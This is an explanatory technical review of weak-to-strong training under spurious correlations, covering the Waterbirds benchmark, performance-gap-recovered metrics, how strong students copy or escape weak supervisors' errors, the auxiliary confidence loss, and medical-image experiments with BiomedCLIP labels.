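# Spurious correlations and minority groups in weak-to-strong training

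## Weak supervisors, strong students and minority groups

Weak-to-strong training trains a machine-learning model on labels from a less capable source. This source, called the weak supervisor, may be a smaller model or a person. The model being trained, called the strong student, is larger and has already learned general patterns from a great deal of data (its pretraining), and is now learning a specific task. Some of the labels are wrong, and researchers want to know whether the student repeats these mistakes or makes fewer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, proposed this setting as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers can already experiment with the stand-in by having a small model supervise a large one.

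A weak supervisor's mistakes are often spread unevenly over the data. Many datasets contain a spurious feature, a property that goes with the right answer in most examples but does not determine it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, use the familiar example of cows, which mostly appear in pastures, and camels, which mostly appear in deserts. The background is the spurious feature, and the animal is the core feature, which determines the label in every example. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows does well on most cows but fails on cows on sand. Examples where the spurious feature agrees with the true label form the majority group, and those where it disagrees form the minority group.

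Liu and colleagues expect the problem in the specialised fields where weak supervision is most attractive. Medical labels may be skewed towards certain patient groups or imaging devices, and driving data may be skewed towards certain weather. People who fine-tune models in these fields can seldom go back and collect balanced data.

### The training procedure

The procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on examples with true labels, that is, they continue its training on the task at hand. The result is the weak supervisor.
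2. The supervisor predicts labels for a second set of examples, which it did not see in training. These predictions are the weak labels, or pseudolabels.
3. Researchers fine-tune the large pretrained model on the second set, using the weak labels in place of the true ones. The result is the strong student.
4. For comparison, they fine-tune the same large model on true labels. The result is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with good supervision.

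Burns and colleagues count three steps because they include the labelling in the first, and the more recent *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also counts three. The second set has to be new to the supervisor, which could otherwise return memorised true labels and pass on few of its mistakes.

The third step trains the student to agree with the weak labels, even when they are wrong, so a student that met this objective perfectly would copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because the pretrained model may already represent the task well, in which case the labels only have to elicit an existing ability rather than teach it. Their students usually outscored their supervisors but usually still fell short of the strong ceiling. *Trust Functions* (2026) still lists that gap among the limits of weak supervision, along with earlier evidence that confidently wrong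 labels do much more damage when the data distribution shifts.

Liu and colleagues write η_ℓ for the minority fraction in the supervisor's labelled data, η_u for the fraction in the student's unlabelled data and η_t for the fraction in the test data. These fractions can differ. For example, a hospital might train the supervisor on images from one scanner, collect the student's images from several, and care about performance on all of them.

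### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the standard image benchmark for spurious features. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The scenes show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

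*ExMap* (2024), a paper on detecting such features without group labels, lists the number of training images in each of the four groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, gives each group's rounded share.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73%) | 184 (4%) |
| Waterbird | 56 (1%) | 1,057 (22%) |

The minority group consists of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and has 240 of the 4,795 training images. Labelling each bird by its background alone would therefore be correct for 95% of the training set. Waterbirds on land are the harder of the two mismatches because both the background and the class frequencies favour the wrong label. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so only the background is misleading for landbirds on water.

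*Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper on group robustness, explains that the test set, unlike the training set, splits both landbirds and waterbirds evenly between land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few images from the rare groups to estimate accuracy on them reliably. Out of 1,000 such images, about 12 would show waterbirds on land, and each one would change the group's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

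A model trained on true labels can still rely on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. After one pass through the data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on the worst of the four groups. With longer training, the network fitted every training image, including the 56 rare ones, but its test accuracy on the worst group was still only 60.0%, compared with 97.3% on average.

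*ExMap* includes a more direct test, which removes the backgrounds from the test images. A standard model's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2%. Part of that fall may come from the odd look of a bird on an empty background, since a model with its last layer retrained to resist the shortcut also lost 29.9 points. The standard model still lost 24 points more, which is a large difference.

Waterbirds is artificial, and in real photographs, object and scene are rarely so easy to separate. Its advantage is that researchers know which feature is spurious and can set the proportions themselves. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses it. Spurious features also occur in data that was not designed to contain them. Sagawa and colleagues used celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, and sentence pairs in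 which words such as "never" correlate with contradiction.

### How a student can correct its supervisor

A student trained only on weak labels can improve on them if its pretraining has made the right inputs similar to one another. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) derived error bounds from this idea and distinguished two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the examples that have them. In coverage expansion, the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabeled because it was not confident or its rule did not apply.

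Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude rule for labelling film reviews. A review gets a positive label if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", a negative label if the reverse is true, and no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule by putting all its weight on the two words. It then repeats every error of the rule and has no basis for classifying the remaining reviews. Lang and colleagues trained a different student, a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts of similar meaning close together. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule mislabelled 11% and the student 4% in the worst of five training runs. Among the positive ones, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student 35%, so the student did not improve on the rule there. On reviews without a weak label, the student's error rates were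 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

The theory explains the difference using neighbourhoods. An input's neighbours might be all inputs within a certain distance in the student's representation, or all fluent paraphrases of a text. Within one true class, an input is good if its weak label is right and bad if it is wrong. The share of bad inputs, α, must be below one half. The class has expansion c if every sufficiently large set of good inputs, making up a fraction u of all the good inputs, has more than a fraction c·u of the bad inputs as neighbours.

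Suppose further that the student is robust, meaning that it gives an input and its neighbours the same label. If it repeats the supervisor's mistake on a bad input, it must then make the same mistake on the good neighbours, where the weak label is right. It pays for that in its own training objective. For a student that is robust on all inputs and fits the weak labels well enough, the bound reads:

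error against the true labels ≤ error against the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

When c = 0, the bound is the same as simply adding the errors, and it does not guarantee any correction. When c exceeds 2/3, the last term is negative, and the structure of the data prevents the student from matching the weak labels perfectly. Inputs on which the student is not robust add another term to the bound.

Lang and colleagues measured an expansion of about 0.85 for the negative reviews and about 0.50 for the positive reviews, which fits where correction occurred. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin, because the measurement relies on a heuristic search for the worst-connected set and the test covers one dataset with one very simple supervisor.

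### When similarity follows the background

Lang and colleagues do not discuss spurious features, but their argument applies to Waterbirds with little change. If a supervisor relies on the background, the good inputs in the waterbird class are mostly birds on water, and the bad ones are mostly birds on land. If the student's representation places a gull in a forest near gulls at sea, the student can generalize from their correct labels and avoid the supervisor's error.

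If the representation sorts images by scene, the same process does harm. The nearest neighbours of the gull in the forest are now the training set's 3,498 landbirds in forests, nearly all of them correctly labelled "landbird". Waterbirds on land are no longer linked to waterbirds on water, so c is close to zero and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The student may even do worse than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land correctly, about 60%. A student that gives similar images the same label will tend to correct isolated errors in the majority group, but also to overrule these 34 correct labels, because they look like noise among so many landbirds.

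Even with a good representation, the bound could also miss errors on a small group, because it limits only the error over a whole class. Waterbirds on land make up only 5% of all waterbirds, so a student could get every one of them wrong and still meet a guarantee of 5% error for the class. The theory allows a finer division of the data, so one could apply it to waterbirds on land alone. The supervisor would then have to label more than half of this group correctly, and the good and bad images within it would have to be neighbours.

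Coverage expansion matters most when researchers discard the supervisor's low-confidence labels. If the supervisor is least confident on images where bird and background conflict, this filter removes those minority images first. The student's predictions on such images then depend entirely on which other images are close to them in its representation.

A second line of theory arrives at a similar place by way of algebra. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider students that learn by least squares on a fixed set of features. Such a student keeps the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express and drops the rest. In mean squared error, its gain over the supervisor is

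gain = (error the student cannot express) − (error the student would make even with perfect labels)

A supervisor's random errors are hard to express in a few features, so the student largely does not reproduce them. Errors that depend on the background are easier to reproduce, because a capable image model almost certainly has features for "forest" and "lake". By this account, the student would inherit the systematic part of its supervisor's error. The identity holds only for linear learners and for averages over all inputs, so it cannot be used to predict the error within a small group, which can rise while the average error falls.

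### Measuring success

Two figures summarise a weak-to-strong experiment. The weak-to-strong gain is the student's test performance minus the supervisor's. The performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced, sets the gain in relation to what was possible:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means the student does as well as if it had learned from true labels. A PGR of 0 means it does no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

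Both figures are calculated from test performance, which can be measured in at least three ways when groups differ in size. The population average counts every example once, so each group's weight is proportional to its size. Group-balanced accuracy gives every group the same weight. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and LaBonte and colleagues describe it as the usual target in work on spurious features.

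Accuracy on the majority and minority groups can diverge widely, as in this invented example. The majority group is 95% of the data and the minority group 5%. The supervisor is right on 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, the student on 96% and 40%, and the strong ceiling on 97% and 80%.

| Test performance (%) | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
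| Population average | 88.5 | 93.2 | 96.15 | +4.7 | 0.61 |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 75 | 68 | 88.5 | −7 | −0.52 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60 | 40 | 80 | −20 | −1.0 |

Judged by the first row, the experiment is a success, with more than half of the gap recovered. In the last row, the student does worse than its supervisor, by as much as training on true labels would have improved on the supervisor. In a sample of 10,000 examples, the student makes 570 fewer mistakes than its supervisor in the majority group and 100 more in the minority group. A researcher who saw only the total, 470 fewer mistakes, would have no reason to suspect a problem.

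Whether the student shows a net gain depends on the minority fraction of the test data, η_t. The student gains 6 points on the majority and loses 20 on the minority, so its gain on a mixed test set is 6 − 26η_t points. For the same two models, the gain is positive when the minority makes up less than about 23% of the test data and negative when it makes up more.

Comparing "average" accuracy across papers therefore requires care. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups in their Waterbirds average by their shares of the training set, which makes it a population average. Liu and colleagues use "average" for η_t = 1/2, where majority and minority count equally. In the example above, the student's average accuracy would be 93.2% by the first convention and 68% by the second. The plain average over the Waterbirds test images is close to the second convention, but it need not weight all four groups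 equally, because only the backgrounds within each class are balanced.

PGR can also mislead because the strong ceiling, though trained on true labels, usually learns from data with the same imbalance. Such a model can do badly on its worst group, where the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained scored 60.0%. If the ceiling in the example had scored 65% on the minority instead of 80%, the student's loss of 20 points would give a PGR of −4. If it had scored below the supervisor's 60%, the denominator would be negative and the student's loss would give a positive PGR. Li and Cai make the related point that beating one's supervisor and matching the student trained on clean labels are separate benchmarks, neither of which implies the other. Matching a ceiling that itself relies on the background is not much of an achievement, so it is safer to read the accuracies before the ratio.

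### Copying, amplifying and escaping

Low worst-group accuracy indicates a problem but not its cause. A student may do badly on waterbirds in forests because it relies on the forest or because it is poor at recognising birds. The gap between majority and minority accuracy better distinguishes these causes. In the example, the gap is 30 points for the supervisor, 56 for the student and 17 for the ceiling.

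A student copies its supervisor's reliance on the spurious feature if its accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups stays about the same, and the evidence for copying is stronger if it also fails on the same images. It amplifies the reliance if the gap widens, as in the example, and escapes it if the gap narrows because minority accuracy improves. A student with 99% on the majority and 65% on the minority would beat the supervisor in both groups but still have the wider gap, at 34 points. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the goal is fewer errors or a more even distribution of errors between the groups.

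Liu and colleagues ask whether the weak-to-strong gain persists at all under spurious correlations. The cases that follow address a somewhat wider question. When a weak supervisor relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, does the student copy that reliance, amplify it or avoid it? And how much of the outcome comes from the supervisor's data, the student's own unlabelled data, or what the student learned to treat as similar during pretraining?

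## The first weak-to-strong experiments and the copying of errors

Burns and colleagues ran the first weak-to-strong experiments in 2023, and much of their paper is about how often a student copies its supervisor's mistakes and what reduces this copying. Although they did not sort their test examples into majority and minority groups, their results are relevant to spurious features because they also tested supervisors whose errors follow a pattern that the student can easily learn.

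### Models, tasks and results

Supervisors and students came from the GPT-4 family, language models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4 but very different sizes. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar topics into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to give the best move in a position. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictions to train assistants like ChatGPT.

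| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little |

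Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, but by very different margins. In chess, fine-tuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor made some students worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

Weak-to-strong training on human preferences has remained difficult. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. They then gave the problem to a team of AI agents, which found a method that scored 0.97. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, it gained only half a point, which is within the noise.

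### How often the student repeats a mistake

The simplest measure of copying is agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If a student agreed with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task, so the students were repeating some of their supervisors' mistakes.

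For yes-or-no questions, agreement also shows how many. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy and b the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then

agreement − student accuracy = (2b − 1)(1 − w)

The student's agreement with its supervisor is higher than its own accuracy exactly when it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions, and its student gives the same answer on 95% of those questions and 60% of the rest, the two models agree on 84.5% of all questions. The student is right on 78.5%, which is 8.5 points better than its supervisor, even though it copies most of the supervisor's errors.

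Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, most clearly on the examples where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues had some reason to expect the opposite, since a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data, and point to similar observations in work on distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's predictions.

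Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this with openly available models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 student-supervisor pairs and 15 of the same language tasks. They then examined the test examples where the supervisor and the strong ceiling differed.

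- Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It repeated the supervisor's mistake in the other 28.1% of cases.
- Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling wrong, the student was right only 42.2% of the time. It went against a correct supervisor more often than it followed one.

The 42.2% matters for minority groups. If the strong ceiling relies on the background, the waterbirds on land that only the supervisor gets right are examples of this kind, and a student that behaved as in these experiments would get more than half of them wrong. Reluctance to copy protects a student from its supervisor's errors, but it can also cost it the supervisor's better judgments. Goel and colleagues did not break their results down by group, so this is an extrapolation from their averages. (They also found larger gains where supervisor and student had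 made less similar mistakes to begin with.)

### Training for too long

A student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor's errors, and Burns and colleagues saw students move toward this during ordinary training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had finished one pass through the training data.

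Copying a supervisor's errors differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises individual training examples. A student that has not yet seen any example twice has had little chance to memorise them. It is learning patterns in the supervisor's labels, which carry over to new examples.

Burns and colleagues identified the point in training at which each student did best on the true test labels. Stopping there would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, compared with the end of training. This is not possible in practice because it requires the true labels. Stopping when the student best matches held-out weak labels is possible, but on the language tasks it recovered only about a third of the 15 points. It is also a poor safeguard against a spurious feature. If the supervisor labels by background, the held-out labels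 will also be based on background, and a student that has learned to do the same will score higher on them.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language experiments with open models, suggests that the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, since the rule produced them. On this account, pretraining nevertheless biases the student toward the real task over the supervisor's crude heuristics. A moderate amount of training leaves this bias intact, but enough training can overwhelm it. The argument depends on which features the student is biased toward, and a model that sorts images by scene may be biased toward the background over the bird.

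In the simulations of *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with only 75 weak labels fitted all of them and stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000 labels, it overtook the supervisor. With 20,000, it overtook the supervisor early in training and then got worse as training continued, the same rise and fall found in earlier work. More weak labels therefore help only up to a point, unless training is stopped before the decline.

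Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a related pattern mathematically: if pretraining has brought the student close enough to a good solution, the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends, based on error bounds, not training too long on weak labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, reported significant overfitting to wrong labels in mathematics as well. They warn that simply discarding the wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student doing poorly on hard ones.

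### Rewarding the student's own predictions

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by changing the training objective. Their auxiliary confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the probability that the student assigns to "yes" for input x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, which serves as the weak label. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for mismatch between a prediction and its target. The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts.

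The formula amounts to training the student on a mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the right answer is "no", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the student gives it 0.4, which rounds to 0. Plain training pulls the student up towards 0.8. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.4, so the student's prediction doesn't change. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.2, and the student becomes more confident in its disagreement.

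Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student could first learn what the task was from the weak labels. They also adjusted the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the best point, rather than the point chosen using weak labels, would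 have added 15 points of PGR with the plain objective but only about 5 with the confidence loss. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

Replications with smaller models have found much weaker effects. EleutherAI paired a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters with a student of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to tell the models apart. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, but the advantage was not statistically significant in either of two tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) describes the improvement for GPT-2 models as modest.

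Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, gave the confidence loss some theoretical support by deriving a bound on the student's error that tightens as the student's predictions become more confident. But in their experiments on two preference datasets, the confidence loss beat plain training in only 7 of 12 comparisons, by at most 1.7 points. None of these tests involved a gap between models as large as the one where Burns and colleagues saw the dramatic gain, so they do not refute that result. They do suggest that the confidence loss does not reliably stop the student from copying errors.

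The method is also risky when the data contain a spurious feature, because the loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, whether or not it is correct. It helps a student that recognises a gull in a forest keep that answer when the supervisor gets the bird wrong, but it works against the supervisor's correct label when the student relies on the forest instead. Waterbirds is also unbalanced. Only 23% of its training images show waterbirds, so a threshold that assigns half of each batch to each class would label many landbirds as waterbirds. Burns and colleagues advise computing the threshold from the supervisor's predictions in such cases, and they report poor results from related confidence losses on highly unbalanced data.

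### Errors that are easy to simulate

An experiment in the paper's appendix tests more directly why students copy some errors and not others. Burns and colleagues took science questions from the SciQ dataset and extracted a mid-sized model's internal features for each question. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers on these features. The supervisor could use only the first k features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any such supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 examples for the student.

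With these labels, the student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned the errors along with the task. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped true labels until the error rate matched the supervisor's. Trained on these labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels themselves, because nothing in the features predicts a random flip. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, because it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

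A supervisor that relies on the background resembles the one in the first of these tests, because its errors also follow features that the student is likely to have. The Waterbirds training set shows how much the pattern of errors matters. A supervisor that mislabels 5% of the images makes about 240 errors. If the errors fall at random, about 3 of the 56 waterbirds on land get the wrong label, and the student can learn from the other 53. If the supervisor labels by background, it mislabels all 56, along with all 184 landbirds on water, so no label in the training set contradicts the background rule.

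Most real supervisors make both kinds of error, as in the mixture, so a student's average accuracy can rise while the errors on minority examples remain. This fits Li and Cai's account of which errors a student inherits. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that even heavy overfitting does not make the student copy errors that lie outside its principal representations. The SciQ experiment is only suggestive here because it used one dataset and linear classifiers, and its supervisors were limited to an arbitrary subset of features rather than a misleading one.

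Two further tests used full fine-tuning. In one, Burns and colleagues flipped the true labels of the longest questions, again matching the error rate of a real weak supervisor. Students overfitted to these errors much faster than to those of a real supervisor, whereas with random flips they often kept improving throughout training. Length is a surface property, like a background, and tying the errors to it was enough to make them easy to learn.

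In the other test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect"). The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The added sentence is an extreme spurious feature because it predicts the weak label perfectly, and the students relied on it almost completely.

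A student model that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the correct answers internally. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the strong model's internal features. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the model's features. They connect this to earlier work on spurious features, in which models trained on biased data gave biased answers but still represented the intended concept well. A small number of true labels might then be enough to correct the output.

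### How human supervision may differ

Burns and colleagues note that their setting may be easier than people supervising advanced models, partly because human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Their students had no particular reason to have learned what mistakes a small language model makes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text. Such a model could fit its raters' mistakes as readily as the students fitted the added sentence, and the finding that larger students copy errors less might no longer hold.

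Second, pretraining data already contain human judgments. Questions much like those in SciQ probably appear in the text the GPT-4 family learned from. Pretraining data would contain no such examples of knowledge beyond the human level, so that knowledge might be harder to elicit.

To test the second concern, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. A smaller student reached a PGR of 0.58. Students can therefore outperform their supervisors without having seen classification labels in pretraining. But unlabeled images still contain correlations, so a model that has seen cows mostly on grass can learn to associate the two.

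### Averages without groups

Burns and colleagues report all these results as accuracy over whole test sets, and for the language tasks they take the median over 22 datasets. They balanced the two answers in each dataset, but not the groups within each answer. They describe their setting as a particularly difficult form of debiasing because the bias is unknown, while most work on debiasing deals with known biases, such as poor performance on a known minority group. According to Liu and colleagues, the weak-to-strong research that followed generally assumed clean data.

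An overall rate of copying can hide large differences between groups. In the previous section's invented example, with 9,500 majority and 500 minority examples, the supervisor makes 950 mistakes in the majority group and 200 in the minority group, and the student makes 380 and 300. If the student's 380 majority-group mistakes are all copies, and its 300 minority-group mistakes are the supervisor's 200 plus 100 new ones, then the student repeats about 50% of the supervisor's mistakes overall, but 40% of those in the majority group and 100% of those in the minority group.

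## Errors tied to a group and errors at random

Two supervisors with the same error rate can produce very different students, because a student learns some patterns of error more easily than others. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) tested this on medical images. They trained some students on a pretrained model's labels and others on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the model's error rate.

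### Medical images with two kinds of error

The supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model that learned from 15 million biomedical figures and their captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Xu and colleagues used three public collections:

- PatchCamelyon (PCAM) has 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, half of which show metastatic breast cancer. BiomedCLIP labelled 72.8% of them correctly.
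- ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. BiomedCLIP judged only whether a lesion was malignant or benign.
- NIH ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 chest X-rays with 15 labels, one for each of 14 findings and one for "No Finding". BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, and Xu and colleagues applied this one answer to all 15 labels.

The students were image networks trained on ordinary photographs. They were much smaller than the supervisor, BiomedCLIP, which was weak only because it did the task poorly. Unlike the students in the earlier experiments, they also received a few true labels, between 10 and 1,000 in this comparison. Xu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The ranges below show how the results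 varied with the number of true labels.

| Collection | Weak labels | Error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM | 50,000 | 27.2% | 0.841 to 0.854 | 0.938 to 0.958 | −0.090 to −0.111 |
| ISIC 2019 | 5,000 | 20.5% | 0.592 to 0.738 | 0.782 to 0.813 | −0.075 to −0.195 |
| Chest X-rays | 5,000 | 28.3% | 0.619 to 0.627 | 0.575 to 0.600 | +0.027 to +0.044 |

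PCAM gives the cleanest of the three comparisons, since it has a single yes-or-no question and equally many images of each class. A student trained on only 1,000 true labels scored 0.936. Adding 50,000 randomly corrupted labels raised this to 0.958, while adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP lowered it to 0.854. BiomedCLIP itself scored about 0.84, so students trained on its labels hardly improved on it. Using larger students did not change this, as the best scores with up to 50 true labels were all between 0.841 and 0.865 across six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters.

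The ISIC gap is harder to interpret. BiomedCLIP's malignant-or-benign labels were wrong in 35.3% of cases, but the random labels were wrong in only 20.5%. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in error rates.

Xu and colleagues describe the student's error as a sum:

error = α/(n_g + λn_w)^β + δ/(1 + γn_g)^ρ + ε

Here n_g is the number of true labels and n_w is the number of weak labels. The first term is the error from having too little data, which both kinds of label reduce. The second term is the supervisor's systematic error, which only true labels reduce. ε is the error that no amount of data removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. With random flips, δ is zero because the flips cancel out over many examples.

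This fits what happened on PCAM as the number of true labels grew. With 10 true labels, adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP raised AUC from 0.579 to 0.846. With 5,000 true labels, adding the same weak labels lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874. The weak labels went from helping to hurting between 50 and 100 true labels, at about the point where students trained without weak labels overtook BiomedCLIP.

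Methods for training on noisy labels gave limited protection. On ISIC, Xu and colleagues tried four alternatives to the usual training objective, including Co-teaching, which uses two networks to discard examples that fit badly. With 50 true labels, every version did worse than training on the true labels alone. With 1,000, Co-teaching raised AUC from 0.624 to 0.755, but training on the true labels alone gave 0.854. This is probably because systematic errors are consistent with one another, so a network can fit them well and is unlikely to discard them until it has enough true labels to contradict them.

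### Why the chest X-rays came out differently

Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rarity of the findings, which each appear in 0.2% to 17.7% of the X-rays. Randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels therefore produces far more false positives than there are true positives. BiomedCLIP's coarse judgment is still informative about most findings, because a patient with any of them is abnormal. With 100 true labels, students of BiomedCLIP reached 0.799 on edema, compared with 0.592 for students trained on random errors.

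A rough calculation shows that this explanation is incomplete. If a finding appears in 250 of 5,000 X-rays, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves 179 of the 250 with a positive label and adds about 1,340 false positives, so 12% of the positive labels are right. Slightly more than half of the X-rays are normal, so if BiomedCLIP errs equally often on normal and abnormal X-rays, it calls about 2,420 of them abnormal. If it also recognises this finding as often as any other, 179 of the 250 get a positive label, but so do about 2,240 X-rays without the finding, and only 7% of the positive labels are right. BiomedCLIP's labels for this finding would be wrong on 46% of the X-rays. The two sets of labels therefore do not have matching error rates for individual findings, because 28.3% is BiomedCLIP's error rate for classifying X-rays as normal or abnormal.

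BiomedCLIP's labels therefore probably contain more false positives than the random ones, yet the students did better with them. A more plausible reason is that about two thirds of these false positives, according to the calculation, are X-rays with some other finding. The student can therefore learn one broad distinction between sick and healthy chests, which ranks most findings better than chance. This distinction has plenty of examples on both sides and takes little data to learn. Students with 100 true labels reached 0.616 using 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels and only 0.624 using 50,000.

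Random flips preserve the correct ranking, since an X-ray with the finding still has a 72% chance of a positive label, compared with 28% for one without it. But the student has to learn 15 patterns, most of them rare, from very noisy labels, and 5,000 X-rays may be too few. If so, the reversal would disappear with more data. Xu and colleagues ran the X-ray comparison only with 5,000 weak labels, so this remains untested.

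Their own theory suggests that it would disappear. In that theory, a weak label's value is the share of the true label's information that it carries, about a tenth for a 5% finding with random flips. 50,000 such labels would then be worth nearly 5,000 true ones, and training on 5,000 true labels gave an AUC of 0.746. This estimate is probably too high, because 5,000 randomly flipped labels would also be worth nearly 500 true ones, yet students with 500 true labels scored 0.641, higher than any student trained on the randomly flipped labels. Even so, 0.746 is well above BiomedCLIP's 0.62.

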